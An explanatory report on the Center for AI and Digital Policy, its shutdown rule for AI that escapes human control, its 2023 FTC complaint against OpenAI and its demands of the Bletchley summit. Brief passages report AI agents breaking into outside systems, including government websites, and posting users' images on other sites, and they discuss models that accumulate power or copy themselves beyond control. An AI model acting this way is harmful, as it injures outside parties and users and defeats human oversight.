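# The Center for AI and Digital Policy on AI safety summits and frontier AI risk

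## What is CAIDP, and what rules does it want for AI?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a non-profit research organisation in Washington, D.C., that wants governments to regulate artificial intelligence on the basis of human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2020. CAIDP ranks countries by their AI policies and sends written advice to governments and international organisations. Since 2023 it has also taken part in the dispute over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments met that year at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of these models. The rules CAIDP promotes predate the dispute and grew largely out of privacy law, which typically deals with a person who wants to know what an institution has decided about them and why.

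### People and methods

Rotenberg came to CAIDP from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group where he was president. He is still CAIDP's executive director, and Merve Hickok is its president and policy director, according to CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* (2026). Hickok also founded AIethicist.org and lectures on data ethics at the University of Michigan. Her title at CAIDP has varied. Carnegie Council's undated biography, *Merve Hickok*, lists her as a senior researcher, and her expert profile at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also titled *Merve Hickok*, lists her as president and research director.

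People trained in CAIDP's AI Policy Clinic do much of its work. In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, slides for a talk in Toronto, Rotenberg (2026) put the network at 2,000 participants in more than 120 countries. Most of the spring 2026 policy teams were organised by international body, with teams for the Council of Europe, the European Union, the OECD, the G7 and G20, and the United Nations. A separate legal group, whose summer members were mostly students, worked on US law.

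The teams correspond to the places CAIDP writes to. It answers official requests for comment and also writes unasked when it thinks an issue needs attention. The list of statements on its site starts in early 2021. In March 2025 it sent seven, to recipients that included the government of Lesotho, a commission on military AI and the US consumer finance regulator, which it wrote to about identity theft. CAIDP also files complaints with regulators, including its March 2023 complaint to the FTC against OpenAI.

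In July 2026, CAIDP joined the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and individual experts in a court brief defending a California law on the disclosure of training data. In November, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of the next UN Secretary-General is critical for AI governance. They quoted the outgoing Secretary-General, António Guterres, on the need to keep AI under human control. Rotenberg had helped write that demand into a set of rules eight years earlier.

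### The AI and Democratic Values Index

CAIDP's largest publication is its yearly ranking of countries, which began in 2021 with 30 countries. The 2026 edition, the sixth, covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages. CAIDP uses laws, official acts and other primary documents to score each country on twelve metrics, and sorts the countries into five tiers.

Several metrics measure whether a government has endorsed international texts and acted on them. The texts include the OECD AI Principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the AI treaty (the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law). Other metrics measure whether the country has an independent agency for AI and rules on algorithmic transparency, and whether the public can find policy documents and has a real chance to take part in making policy. Rotenberg's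 slides list public participation twice, and he added that a country that excludes civil society cannot reach the top tier.

For 2026, Rotenberg listed Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Tier I. The United States fell to Tier III. He attributed the drop to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments and its repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026), a news report on what appears to be the same index, also places the country in the middle of the ranking and suggests that state laws kept it from ranking lower.

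The ranking measures what governments have signed and set up, not how many people AI has harmed. Since CAIDP campaigns for the AI treaty, a high score partly reflects agreement with CAIDP. None of the twelve metrics deals specifically with frontier AI, so a government could do well on all of them without requiring any safety tests of frontier models, though Rotenberg did count the UK's AI Safety Institute among that country's strengths. CAIDP's recommendations cover more than the metrics do. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) recommends, among other things, liability rules for AI and human oversight throughout a system's life, with a duty to shut it down.

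### The Universal Guidelines for AI

That duty comes from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which predates CAIDP by two years and which Rotenberg helped to draft while he was at EPIC. The Public Voice, a civil society coalition that EPIC established, released the Guidelines in Brussels on 23 October 2018, when the world's data protection commissioners were meeting there. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) called them the first human rights framework for AI and reported support from more than 150 experts and 40 organisations. Whether they were the first is open to doubt, because the drafters' reference list includes the Toronto Declaration, which had applied human rights law to machine learning some months earlier.

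EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* sorted the twelve principles into rights, obligations and prohibitions. The drafters followed data protection law in giving rights to individuals and duties to institutions.

The Right to Transparency lets people learn the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it. The explanatory memorandum for The Public Voice concedes that an individual may be unable to interpret a particular decision, but still requires that an explanation be possible. The Right to Human Determination entitles people to a final decision by a person. Since nobody can insert a human decision before every move of a self-driving car, the memorandum instead calls for a human assessment of the outcome when something goes wrong with such systems.

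**Obligations.** Eight principles bind the institutions that develop or deploy AI, and about half of them concern the quality of decisions:

- Identification: the public must be able to learn which institution is responsible for a system.
- Fairness: institutions must keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of their systems. The drafters thought that looking at outcomes alone was not enough to judge this.
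- Accuracy, reliability and validity: institutions must ensure all three in the decisions that their systems make.
- Data quality: they must establish where their data came from and vouch for its quality and relevance.

The other four have more to do with danger:

- Assessment and accountability: an institution must evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and must answer for its decisions.
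- Public safety: where AI controls physical devices, the institution must assess the risks and put safety controls in place.
- Cybersecurity: it must secure its systems against attack.
- Termination: it must shut down a system that has escaped human control.

No institution may run a secret profiling system, and no national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. The drafters limited the scoring ban to governments because competition and regulation might restrain a private company's scoring, but nothing comparable would restrain a government's.

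The memorandum contains a second stop rule. It says that a central purpose of assessment is to determine whether an institution should establish the system at all. If the assessment reveals substantial risks, such as risks to public safety or cybersecurity, "the project should not move forward". This rule applies before release, when the developer can still withhold the system. Its scope is less clear. The memorandum covers only systems that affect people's rights, and it was written mainly with decisions on jobs, housing, credit and criminal sentences in mind.

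### The Termination Obligation

Under the twelfth principle, any institution that has set up an AI system has an "affirmative obligation" to shut it down once people can no longer control it. In legal usage, "affirmative" means that the institution must act without waiting for a complaint or an order. The drafters called the principle "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system" and explained that systems must remain within human control and should be terminated if they cannot.

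A draft from a few weeks earlier, dated 10 September 2018 and kept by EPIC, imposed the duty if the institution "will lose control of the system". On a natural reading, an institution that foresaw losing control would have had to act in advance. The final wording refers to human control in general rather than the institution's own, and the duty arises only once that control is no longer possible. This is awkward, because switching a system off is itself a way of controlling it. The principle makes most sense for a system whose behaviour people can no longer direct but whose power supply they can still cut. For a system that has copied itself to other people's computers, the draft rule might have been more useful.

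Both versions predate the public debate over large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. EPIC (2018) presented the Termination Obligation to the US National Science Foundation, in comments on federal research strategy, three days after the Brussels announcement. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years later, in November 2022, so the obligation was not a response to GPT-4 or to the 2023 calls for a pause.

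Despite the early date, the drafters had heard of larger dangers. The Universal Guidelines cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which mention catastrophic and existential risks by name. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, had drawn up those principles with AI researchers. The Universal Guidelines themselves do not mention these risks. The drafters based the shutdown rule on the premise that someone must always be responsible for a machine, so they did not need to predict how powerful machines would become.

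### The OECD AI Principles

Civil society groups wanted the Universal Guidelines to influence governments, and the OECD was an early target. CSISAC, the council that represents civil society at the OECD, announced in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that it would use the guidelines as its main reference on AI and propose them for the OECD's own work. The OECD's member governments adopted their AI Principles in May 2019. Rotenberg has served on the OECD's expert group on AI.

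The guidelines and the OECD's 2019 principles both call for transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. In the principles, governments also asked that people harmed by an AI system be able to challenge the result, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Factors and logic are two of the three things covered by the guidelines' Right to Transparency. The governments also gave the capacity for "human determination" as an example of a safeguard. The similar wording fits with the civil society campaign, but it does not prove that the OECD's drafters borrowed from the guidelines, since both groups drew on the same body of data protection law.

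The OECD AI Principles are a recommendation without legal force, and they omit both the ban on government scoring and the duty to terminate. Governments moved some way towards a duty to terminate when they revised the principles in 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm. The Termination Obligation goes further by requiring an institution to shut a system down, rather than only to have the means to do so.

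CAIDP has nonetheless made the OECD AI Principles its common standard. Two of the twelve metrics in its ranking depend on them, and the first finding of its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* was that the principles had framed the global debate. CAIDP probably relies on them because dozens of governments have endorsed them, so it can hold those governments to a promise they have made.

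### A refused loan and a runaway model

CAIDP favours rights-based accountability, which means governing AI through rights that people can invoke and duties that regulators or courts can enforce against those who build or use it. The debate over frontier AI centres instead on catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example from AI-aided weapons or from losing control of an AI system. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado described lawmakers who want extra safety duties for the few models that might cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, but who are struggling to identify those models.

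Suppose a bank's algorithm turns down a woman's loan application. She is the one harmed, and the bank owes her a duty. Under the Universal Guidelines, she has the right to know which factors counted against her and to have a person make the final decision. If the bank relied on someone else's debts, it has also failed in its duty of data quality. The guidelines are not law, but existing law provides much of the same protection. A US lender must give her specific reasons for the refusal, and in the European Union she can generally contest a fully automated decision like this and ask for a human to intervene. She can go to a regulator or to court. If she wins, a fresh decision or damages may make up for most of her loss.

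If a developer can no longer control one of its frontier models, the Termination Obligation requires it to shut the model down, even if the model has not harmed anyone yet. The people at risk could be strangers in another country or, if the warnings of existential risk are right, everyone. Compensating them after a catastrophe would do little good, and it would be impossible after human extinction. But no individual has received a decision that she could contest beforehand, and the guidelines name no authority to order the shutdown and no penalty for a developer who delays.

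Events in 2026 have made the example less remote. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new disclosures by AI companies that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside systems during testing, including government websites. Such a break-in does not meet the condition in the Termination Obligation as long as the company can still stop its agents. But it has identifiable victims, and the owner of a breached website could in principle sue, much as the rejected borrower could. The roundup also notes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such a ban is closer to what a runaway model would require, because it would bind the developer before anyone had suffered a loss to sue over.

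## How did CAIDP respond to the 2023 calls for a pause?

In March 2023 CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to halt new commercial releases of GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. It announced the plan on 20 March, more than a week before the pause letter made headlines. Rotenberg signed that letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. CAIDP presented the two demands as one, although they would have stopped different activities at different companies.

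### From testimony to complaint

On 6 March, Rotenberg and Hickok published *Regulating A.I.: The U.S. Needs to Act* in the New York Times. Two days later, Hickok told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the guardrails, laws and government expertise to manage the changes AI was bringing. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following week, and CAIDP's demands became more specific. Its 19 March presentation was titled *Hitting the Pause Button: A Moratorium for Generative AI*.

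The next day Hickok and Rotenberg wrote an open message for CAIDP, which CAIDP (2023) keeps on its web page about the OpenAI case. They objected that generative AI systems fabricate information and that nobody had independently assessed GPT-4 before its release. They wanted a moratorium on new commercial versions until safeguards existed, FTC rules for the whole industry, and a national commission on AI's effects. They also argued, for reasons that had little to do with consumer protection, that unless people kept control of these systems, nobody could manage "the catastrophic outcomes that may emerge".

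The pause letter is dated 22 March, which Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, treats as its anniversary, but the press did not report it until a week later. CAIDP was therefore not reacting to the published letter. It is harder to say whether CAIDP made its plans independently. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that its staff had consulted AI experts and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs while writing the letter. It did not name the NGOs, and Rotenberg headed an organisation of that kind.

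Rotenberg signed the letter in his own name, with his CAIDP title beside it. In Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), he gave the rapid deployment of generative AI as the reason for a pause and called the letter "timely and important". On Fox News he described Elon Musk's call for a pause as "exactly correct". His signature does not show that he believed in existential risk, since Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who also signed, told Wired that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers and did not agree with everything in the letter.

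CAIDP endorsed the letter as an organisation on 30 March, when it filed *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), its complaint to the FTC.

### What each demand would have stopped

| | Pause letter | FTC complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who would stop | All AI laboratories, in practice the few able to train beyond GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| What would stop | Training of more powerful systems | Further commercial deployment of GPT |
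| For how long | At least six months | No fixed term |
| On whose authority | The laboratories' own, with a government moratorium if they failed to act quickly | The FTC's, under existing consumer law |
| What would end it | The end of the agreed period, which laboratories were to spend on shared safety protocols | Independent assessment and compliance with the FTC's AI guidance |

The Future of Life Institute specified that its pause did not cover systems already on the market, so OpenAI could have honoured the letter while selling GPT-4 to as many customers as it liked. The letter therefore offered little to people whom GPT-4 had already misled. It might also have required no change from OpenAI at first, since the company told Wired that it was not training GPT-5 at the time. The order that CAIDP sought in its complaint would have let OpenAI keep training a successor in private, and Google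 could have kept both training and selling its models. That order offered little to people who feared that a laboratory might lose control of a model during training.

CAIDP blurred the difference between pausing training and suspending deployment. It told the FTC that leading experts had called for a suspension of "the further deployment" of large language models, and that this was "precisely the focus of this Complaint". In the next paragraph it quoted the letter's actual request, which concerned training. CAIDP was also unclear about whether GPT-4 could stay on sale. In the complaint it asked the FTC to stop "further" releases and deployment, but in the headline of its press release, *CAIDP Files Formal Complaint with FTC* (2023), it called for the suspension of sales, "including GPT-4".

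CAIDP's plan was stronger than the letter's on the question of who had authority to impose a pause. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. An agreement among rivals to pause might also have been illegal. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out in *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) that companies that agree to release products more slowly are arguably agreeing to reduce output, which competition law normally condemns. Regulators who imposed the same delay might be able to justify it.

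Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, thought the pause letter was itself harmful. Its focus on hypothetical risks, she said, "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She was more worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the market, that creative workers would lose their jobs and that companies were overselling their products. Her criticism applies to Rotenberg's signature, but much less to the complaint, in which CAIDP asked an existing agency to enforce an existing law against a product on sale. CAIDP also quoted her in the complaint, from an earlier remark about hype that distracts from the industry's dependence on a few firms.

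CAIDP does not seem to have answered Myers West directly. The Future of Life Institute responded to the general charge, writing that present harms and the dangers of more powerful AI were "not mutually exclusive challenges". The institute also mentioned CAIDP's request to the FTC as part of a wider momentum for action. From the industry's side, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation thought the alarm was misplaced, writing, "The sky is not falling, and Skynet is not on the horizon" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*).

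### The legal argument

CAIDP argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-4 was both deceptive and unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits such practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

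CAIDP's complaint to the FTC relied heavily on what the agency had told companies about AI since 2016. In 2020 the FTC had written that AI should be transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound, and should foster accountability. CAIDP alleged that GPT-4 met none of these requirements. Ten days before CAIDP filed, the FTC had said that warning customers about misuse was hardly enough to deter bad actors, and that companies should build durable safeguards into the product. CAIDP used this guidance to criticize OpenAI's usage policy, which banned dozens of uses and told business customers in fields such as medicine and finance to show their users a disclaimer. CAIDP called it unconscionable to sell a product with so many known risks and then disclaim responsibility for them.

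The FTC's guidance explains how the agency reads the law but is not itself law, so a company that ignores it is liable only if its conduct is also unfair or deceptive. CAIDP tried to strengthen its case by citing the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI as "established public policies", which the FTC may consider when it judges unfairness. That description is plausible for the OECD AI Principles, because the US government had endorsed them, but hard to justify for the Universal Guidelines, whose supporters were experts and civil society organisations. Even an established policy cannot be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness, as CAIDP acknowledged by quoting the statute in a footnote.

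CAIDP took much of its evidence from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the company described the model's risks and its own safety work. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, help identify private individuals when combined with outside data, and make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper. It had also warned that the model invented facts more convincingly than its predecessors. CAIDP argued from these admissions that OpenAI had released GPT-4 with full knowledge of the dangers.

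CAIDP's use of OpenAI's own admissions makes it hard for the company to plead ignorance. But most of the admissions concern what GPT-4 might do, and the FTC would still have needed to show actual or likely injury. The tactic also penalises candour, because a company that published less would have given CAIDP less to quote. O'Melveny remarked on the irony that CAIDP accused OpenAI of secrecy while quoting at length from two of its reports. CAIDP's specific complaint, however, was that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training methods, so outsiders could not test the company's assurances.

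**The harms.** CAIDP grouped its allegations under bias, children's safety, consumer protection, cybersecurity, deception, privacy, transparency and public safety. The evidence is uneven.

- On privacy, CAIDP could point to real failures. ChatGPT had shown some users other people's chat histories, and a researcher had described a way to take over accounts and see billing information. CAIDP also accused OpenAI of ignoring European data protection law, which the FTC does not enforce.
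- On cybersecurity, it cited the security company Check Point, which had found criminals with little or no coding experience using ChatGPT to write malicious software.
- On children's safety, its main example was My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl had received advice on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. CAIDP added that OpenAI's system card gave no details of safety checks for children.
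- On consumer protection, it mostly repeated questions from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, about what might happen if banks and insurers adopted ChatGPT. BEUC's deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, sat on CAIDP's board. CAIDP disclosed this in its press release but not in the complaint.

CAIDP's boldest legal step was to ask the FTC to treat GPT-4's false answers, which the industry calls hallucinations, as deception. But a chatbot's wrong answer about history is not obviously a statement by OpenAI about its product, and OpenAI had warned users that such answers occur. Another allegation fits ordinary deception law better. CAIDP quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on material from its training data. If they were right, OpenAI's advertised exam results overstated what the model could do.

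CAIDP stated the test for unfairness twice but never applied it in full to any of these harms. It never weighed GPT-4's benefits against the injuries, although the statute requires it. That may not matter much in a request for an investigation, since the FTC would gather its own evidence, but the agency could not have won a contested case on the complaint as it stood.

**The requests.** CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, to find that the release of GPT-4 broke the law, and to take these steps:

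- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI;
- require independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment;
- require compliance with the FTC's AI guidance before further deployment;
- require independent assessment throughout the life of GPT;
- set up a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4;
- begin making rules to set baseline standards for generative AI products.

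The demand for assessment before deployment follows the Universal Guidelines, which CAIDP quoted on this point. Only the last request would have bound OpenAI's competitors.

### Weapons and loss of control

In its first paragraph, CAIDP listed "Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons" among the dangers that OpenAI had acknowledged, but it did not develop the point. It also quoted the Termination Obligation, the duty to shut down a system that humans can no longer control, but did not allege that anyone had lost control of GPT-4 or ask OpenAI to shut it down.

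In the section on public safety, CAIDP cited two passages from the system card to show that OpenAI had understood the risks and released GPT-4 anyway. In the first, OpenAI warned that more powerful models might develop the ability to make long-term plans and to accumulate power and resources. In the second, OpenAI described asking forecasters how the release might speed up competition among AI companies. They predicted that delaying it another six months would slow that competition.

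CAIDP then conceded that existential risk "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority". It still thought the subject relevant and cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had argued that economic pressure to deploy AI makes a catastrophe more likely. The concession was sensible because, although a catastrophe would injure consumers, CAIDP would have had to persuade the FTC that GPT-4 was likely to cause one. Gizmodo's *AI Ethics Group Says ChatGPT Violates FTC Rules, Calls for Investigation* (2023) observed that CAIDP mostly avoided predictions about the end of humanity. Hickok and Rotenberg had written more freely in their message of 20 March, where they gave fear of losing control as a reason to act. In the complaint, CAIDP based its case for a halt on harms that a consumer agency could recognise.

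### Doubts that consumer law could halt a model

O'Melveny's lawyers thought a quick halt was unlikely. Five days after the filing, they wrote that it was unclear whether the FTC had the authority to grant everything CAIDP wanted. The agency could demand documents from OpenAI, and it could seek an injunction if it had reason to believe that the company was breaking the law, which would probably require an investigation first. Rules for the industry would take longer still, because the FTC would have to invite comments and offer an informal hearing. The lawyers also raised the political objection that a pause might help China overtake the United States.

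CAIDP partly answered the question of the FTC's authority. Its case page cited two settlements, from 2021 and 2022, in which the FTC had required companies to delete algorithms as well as the data behind them. The agency had therefore already used consumer law to remove a model from use. But the FTC had accused both companies of mishandling the data they used to build their algorithms. CAIDP's objections to GPT-4 were much broader. Its main complaint was that nobody had shown the product to be safe, and the FTC would have had to extend the remedy to cover that. On international competition, Hickok and Rotenberg had written that other countries were racing to establish legal safeguards while the United States did little. This suggested that the country was behind on regulation, but it did not resolve the concern that a pause would put it behind in AI development.

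On 31 March, the day after CAIDP filed, Italy's data protection authority barred OpenAI from gathering data on users in Italy. O'Melveny noted that the authority saw no legal basis for training models on personal data and objected that OpenAI did not verify users' ages. The order gave CAIDP some support, because a regulator could evidently act fast against a chatbot under existing law. But the Italian authority was enforcing a general privacy law, which the United States lacks.

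### What the FTC did

The FTC confirmed to Gizmodo that it had the complaint and declined to comment. CAIDP later asked the agency in person whether it had opened an investigation, and protested that it had not received even an acknowledgement. On 10 July 2023 it filed a supplement with new evidence. Within days the press reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) described an inquiry into the collection of public data and the publication of false information.

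CAIDP called the FTC's investigation of OpenAI the one it had requested, and wrote that the agency's demand for documents "closely traces" the concerns in CAIDP's filings. According to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency wanted OpenAI's advertising and public statements about its products' accuracy, its disclosures of their risks, and any research into what consumers understood. CAIDP had raised most of these matters in March.

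The complaint may well have prompted or hastened the FTC's investigation, but the resemblance between them does not prove this, and the FTC does not appear to have credited CAIDP with doing either. CAIDP had built its case from the FTC's own guidance, so the agency's staff could have arrived at similar questions on their own. They were already writing about deceptive chatbots before CAIDP filed, and they also asked about damage to personal reputations, which was not among the main harms in the March complaint. The July supplement probably came too late to shape the demand.

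In November 2023 CAIDP filed a 37-page second supplement describing enforcement against OpenAI abroad, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments that it said OpenAI had broken. It urged the FTC to order safeguards for ChatGPT. In a letter to the agency's chair, Lina Khan, it quoted President Biden's new executive order on AI, in which he promised to enforce existing consumer protection law.

The FTC does not appear to have announced any result of that investigation, and its priorities changed under President Trump. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to review its past orders and seek to change those that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, as Mintz's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Consent Order in Shift Toward Federal AI Policy* (2026) reports. The decision made the kind of order CAIDP wanted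 against OpenAI less likely.

The FTC changed course again in 2026. It opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and confirmed it on 30 September. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) connected the investigation to recent break-ins by AI agents, not to CAIDP's complaint. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, relayed a report that the FTC would look for unfair or deceptive practices and probably for harm to consumers from rogue agents. In one possible example, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times. Such an incident is both a failure of control and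 a privacy injury, so the FTC can pursue it without any theory of existential risk.

On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages. The agency wanted marketing materials and records of security failures, privacy practices and safeguards, and planned to make senior executives testify, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Such demands let the FTC gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, but do not establish that a company broke the law. OpenAI had meanwhile postponed its newest model over safety concerns, without an FTC order.

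## What did CAIDP ask of the AI summits?

While the FTC was investigating OpenAI, CAIDP took its case for limits on frontier AI to the British government. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. CAIDP wanted the agenda to cover more than the dangers of the newest models, and it wanted the summit to do more about those dangers by endorsing the Termination Obligation. Governments accepted some of CAIDP's language on rights and fairness, but not this shutdown duty or any ban.

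### Three demands and a warning

CAIDP had already lobbied Britain in 2021 against a plan to remove Article 22, the data protection rule that protects people from fully automated decisions. It later told the Economist that Britain's "light-touch" approach was unlikely to make AI safe, and suggested the Universal Guidelines as an alternative.

In *The UK AI Summit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 27 September 2023, Hickok and Rotenberg called for civil society to take part in the summit, for fairness to be on the agenda along with safety, and for human rights and democratic values to remain central. They signed the article with their CAIDP titles, and CAIDP lists it among its own articles and statements, so it is reasonable to treat it as the organisation's view.

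CAIDP complained about participation, noting that Sunak's preliminary announcement had quoted only technology executives. CAIDP recommended the American example, in which President Biden's staff had also met the executives but then quickly asked civil society and labour leaders for advice.

Hickok and Rotenberg agreed that reducing risk was "a top priority", but they wanted equal priority for fair treatment and for people's ability to contest decisions that went against them. They feared that governments rushing to address existential risk would ignore AI's existing effects on housing, credit, employment, education and criminal justice.

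With their third demand, Hickok and Rotenberg warned that some countries emphasising safety and security were requiring people to identify themselves before using AI. They said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, favoured such requirements while arguing against regulation of their own services. They added that Altman had a stake in identity checks through a company that was building a biometric database from eye scans.

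An identity check might help a company trace someone who asked a chatbot for help with a weapon, but it would also link everyone else's questions to their names. Hickok and Rotenberg wanted governments to drop identity requirements and use technical methods that collect little or no personal data. They did not explain how those methods would help find a dangerous user.

They also asked Britain to ban certain uses of AI at home: social scoring, mass surveillance, predictive policing, emotion detection and software that sorts people by their biometric data. Britain had already agreed to oppose the first two when it endorsed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. All five are ways institutions use AI on people, and most do not require a frontier model.

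### The letter to Sunak

CAIDP wrote to Sunak as an organisation on 16 October. In the excerpts it published on its web page *UK AI Summit* (2023), it repeated that civil society and independent academics must sit with ministers and chief executives and not be "relegated to fringe events".

It then asked for prohibitions on developing and deploying "certain AI systems", citing people on both sides of the AI debate. A former UN human rights chief had called for a moratorium on systems that violate human rights, and computer scientists had called for a pause on advanced AI. CAIDP did not clearly ask Sunak to impose that pause. It was more precise about loss of control, proposing that the summit endorse the Termination Obligation as "one concrete outcome".

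CAIDP had asked for less in its FTC complaint. An endorsement would not have bound any company, but it would have given the obligation government support, which the Universal Guidelines lacked.

### What governments accepted at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government also published its own account of the discussions, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The other countries did not negotiate that account, and many of its ideas are suggestions by unnamed participants, so it is weaker evidence than the declaration of what governments accepted.

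| CAIDP's demand | Bletchley Declaration | Chair's summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society at the table | Civil society named among those who must work together | Civil society present on both days | Partly met |
| Fairness alongside safety | Fairness and bias recognised, with no specific measures | Present harms to receive the same urgency as frontier risks | Partly met |
| Human rights and democratic values | Human rights, but not democracy | Both, with a welcome for the AI treaty talks | Partly met |
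| No identity checks on AI users | Privacy in general terms only | Not among the policies listed for later summits | Absent |
| Prohibitions | None | A suggestion that developers prove models safe before release | Absent |
| Termination Obligation | None | A suggestion of an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure | Absent |

On fairness, the governments came close to CAIDP's wording. They named housing, employment, education and justice as areas where AI was already in use and posed significant risks, leaving out only credit from Hickok and Rotenberg's five areas. But their agenda for joint work covered only frontier risk, through shared research and national safety policies, and the Declaration gave a rejected job applicant nothing she could use.

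The Declaration mentions human rights three times but never mentions democracy or the rule of law. China's participation may explain the omission.

They also accepted much of the reasoning behind the Termination Obligation. They acknowledged "unintended issues of control" in frontier models and the potential for catastrophic harm, and responded by calling for testing, evaluation and transparency. The off-switch suggested in the chair's summary came closest to CAIDP's proposal, but the suggestion included no duty to use it and covered only critical infrastructure and similar uses.

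CAIDP would have been more pleased with the summary's suggestion that, in some circumstances, governments might presume a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and might require it to pass "gates" before release. CAIDP had asked the FTC for something similar, an independent assessment before any further GPT deployment. The companies at Bletchley agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but voluntarily, which Sunak preferred for the time being. Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reports that he thought binding requirements would probably be necessary but that it was time to move quickly without laws.

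CAIDP is not among the 112 names on the attendee list that it copied from the Financial Times onto its own summit page, nor is it on the official list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Neither list shows whether CAIDP sought an invitation. The government invited 46 academic and civil society organisations, including critics such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, some of those who attended pointed out that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, and they called for mandatory transparency and testing.

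### The civil society open letter

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made a sharper complaint in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated it. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* summarises their objections to a closed event dominated by "Big Tech" and "overly focused on speculative risks". The signatories wanted attention to what AI was already doing. Computer Weekly quoted their examples, including biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and a few large companies squeezing out small businesses and artists.

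CAIDP shared most of these concerns and had predictive policing on its own list of uses to ban. It is uncertain whether CAIDP signed. The organisers named fifteen signatory organisations in their announcement, including Amnesty International, Privacy International and the AI Now Institute. CAIDP was not among them, but the organisers left most of the other signatories unnamed.

The two letters differ in what they asked governments to do about loss of control. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group criticised the agenda's focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" while British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias. CAIDP also wanted present harms on the agenda, but it did not ask Sunak to spend less time on future ones. It proposed that the summit produce a rule about runaway systems, the kind of risk Burke thought was taking attention from present harms.

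### Seoul and Paris

The next two summits took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. No direct statement by CAIDP or its leaders about either summit has been found. They may still have made one that CAIDP's list of statements leaves out, as it does the letter to Sunak.

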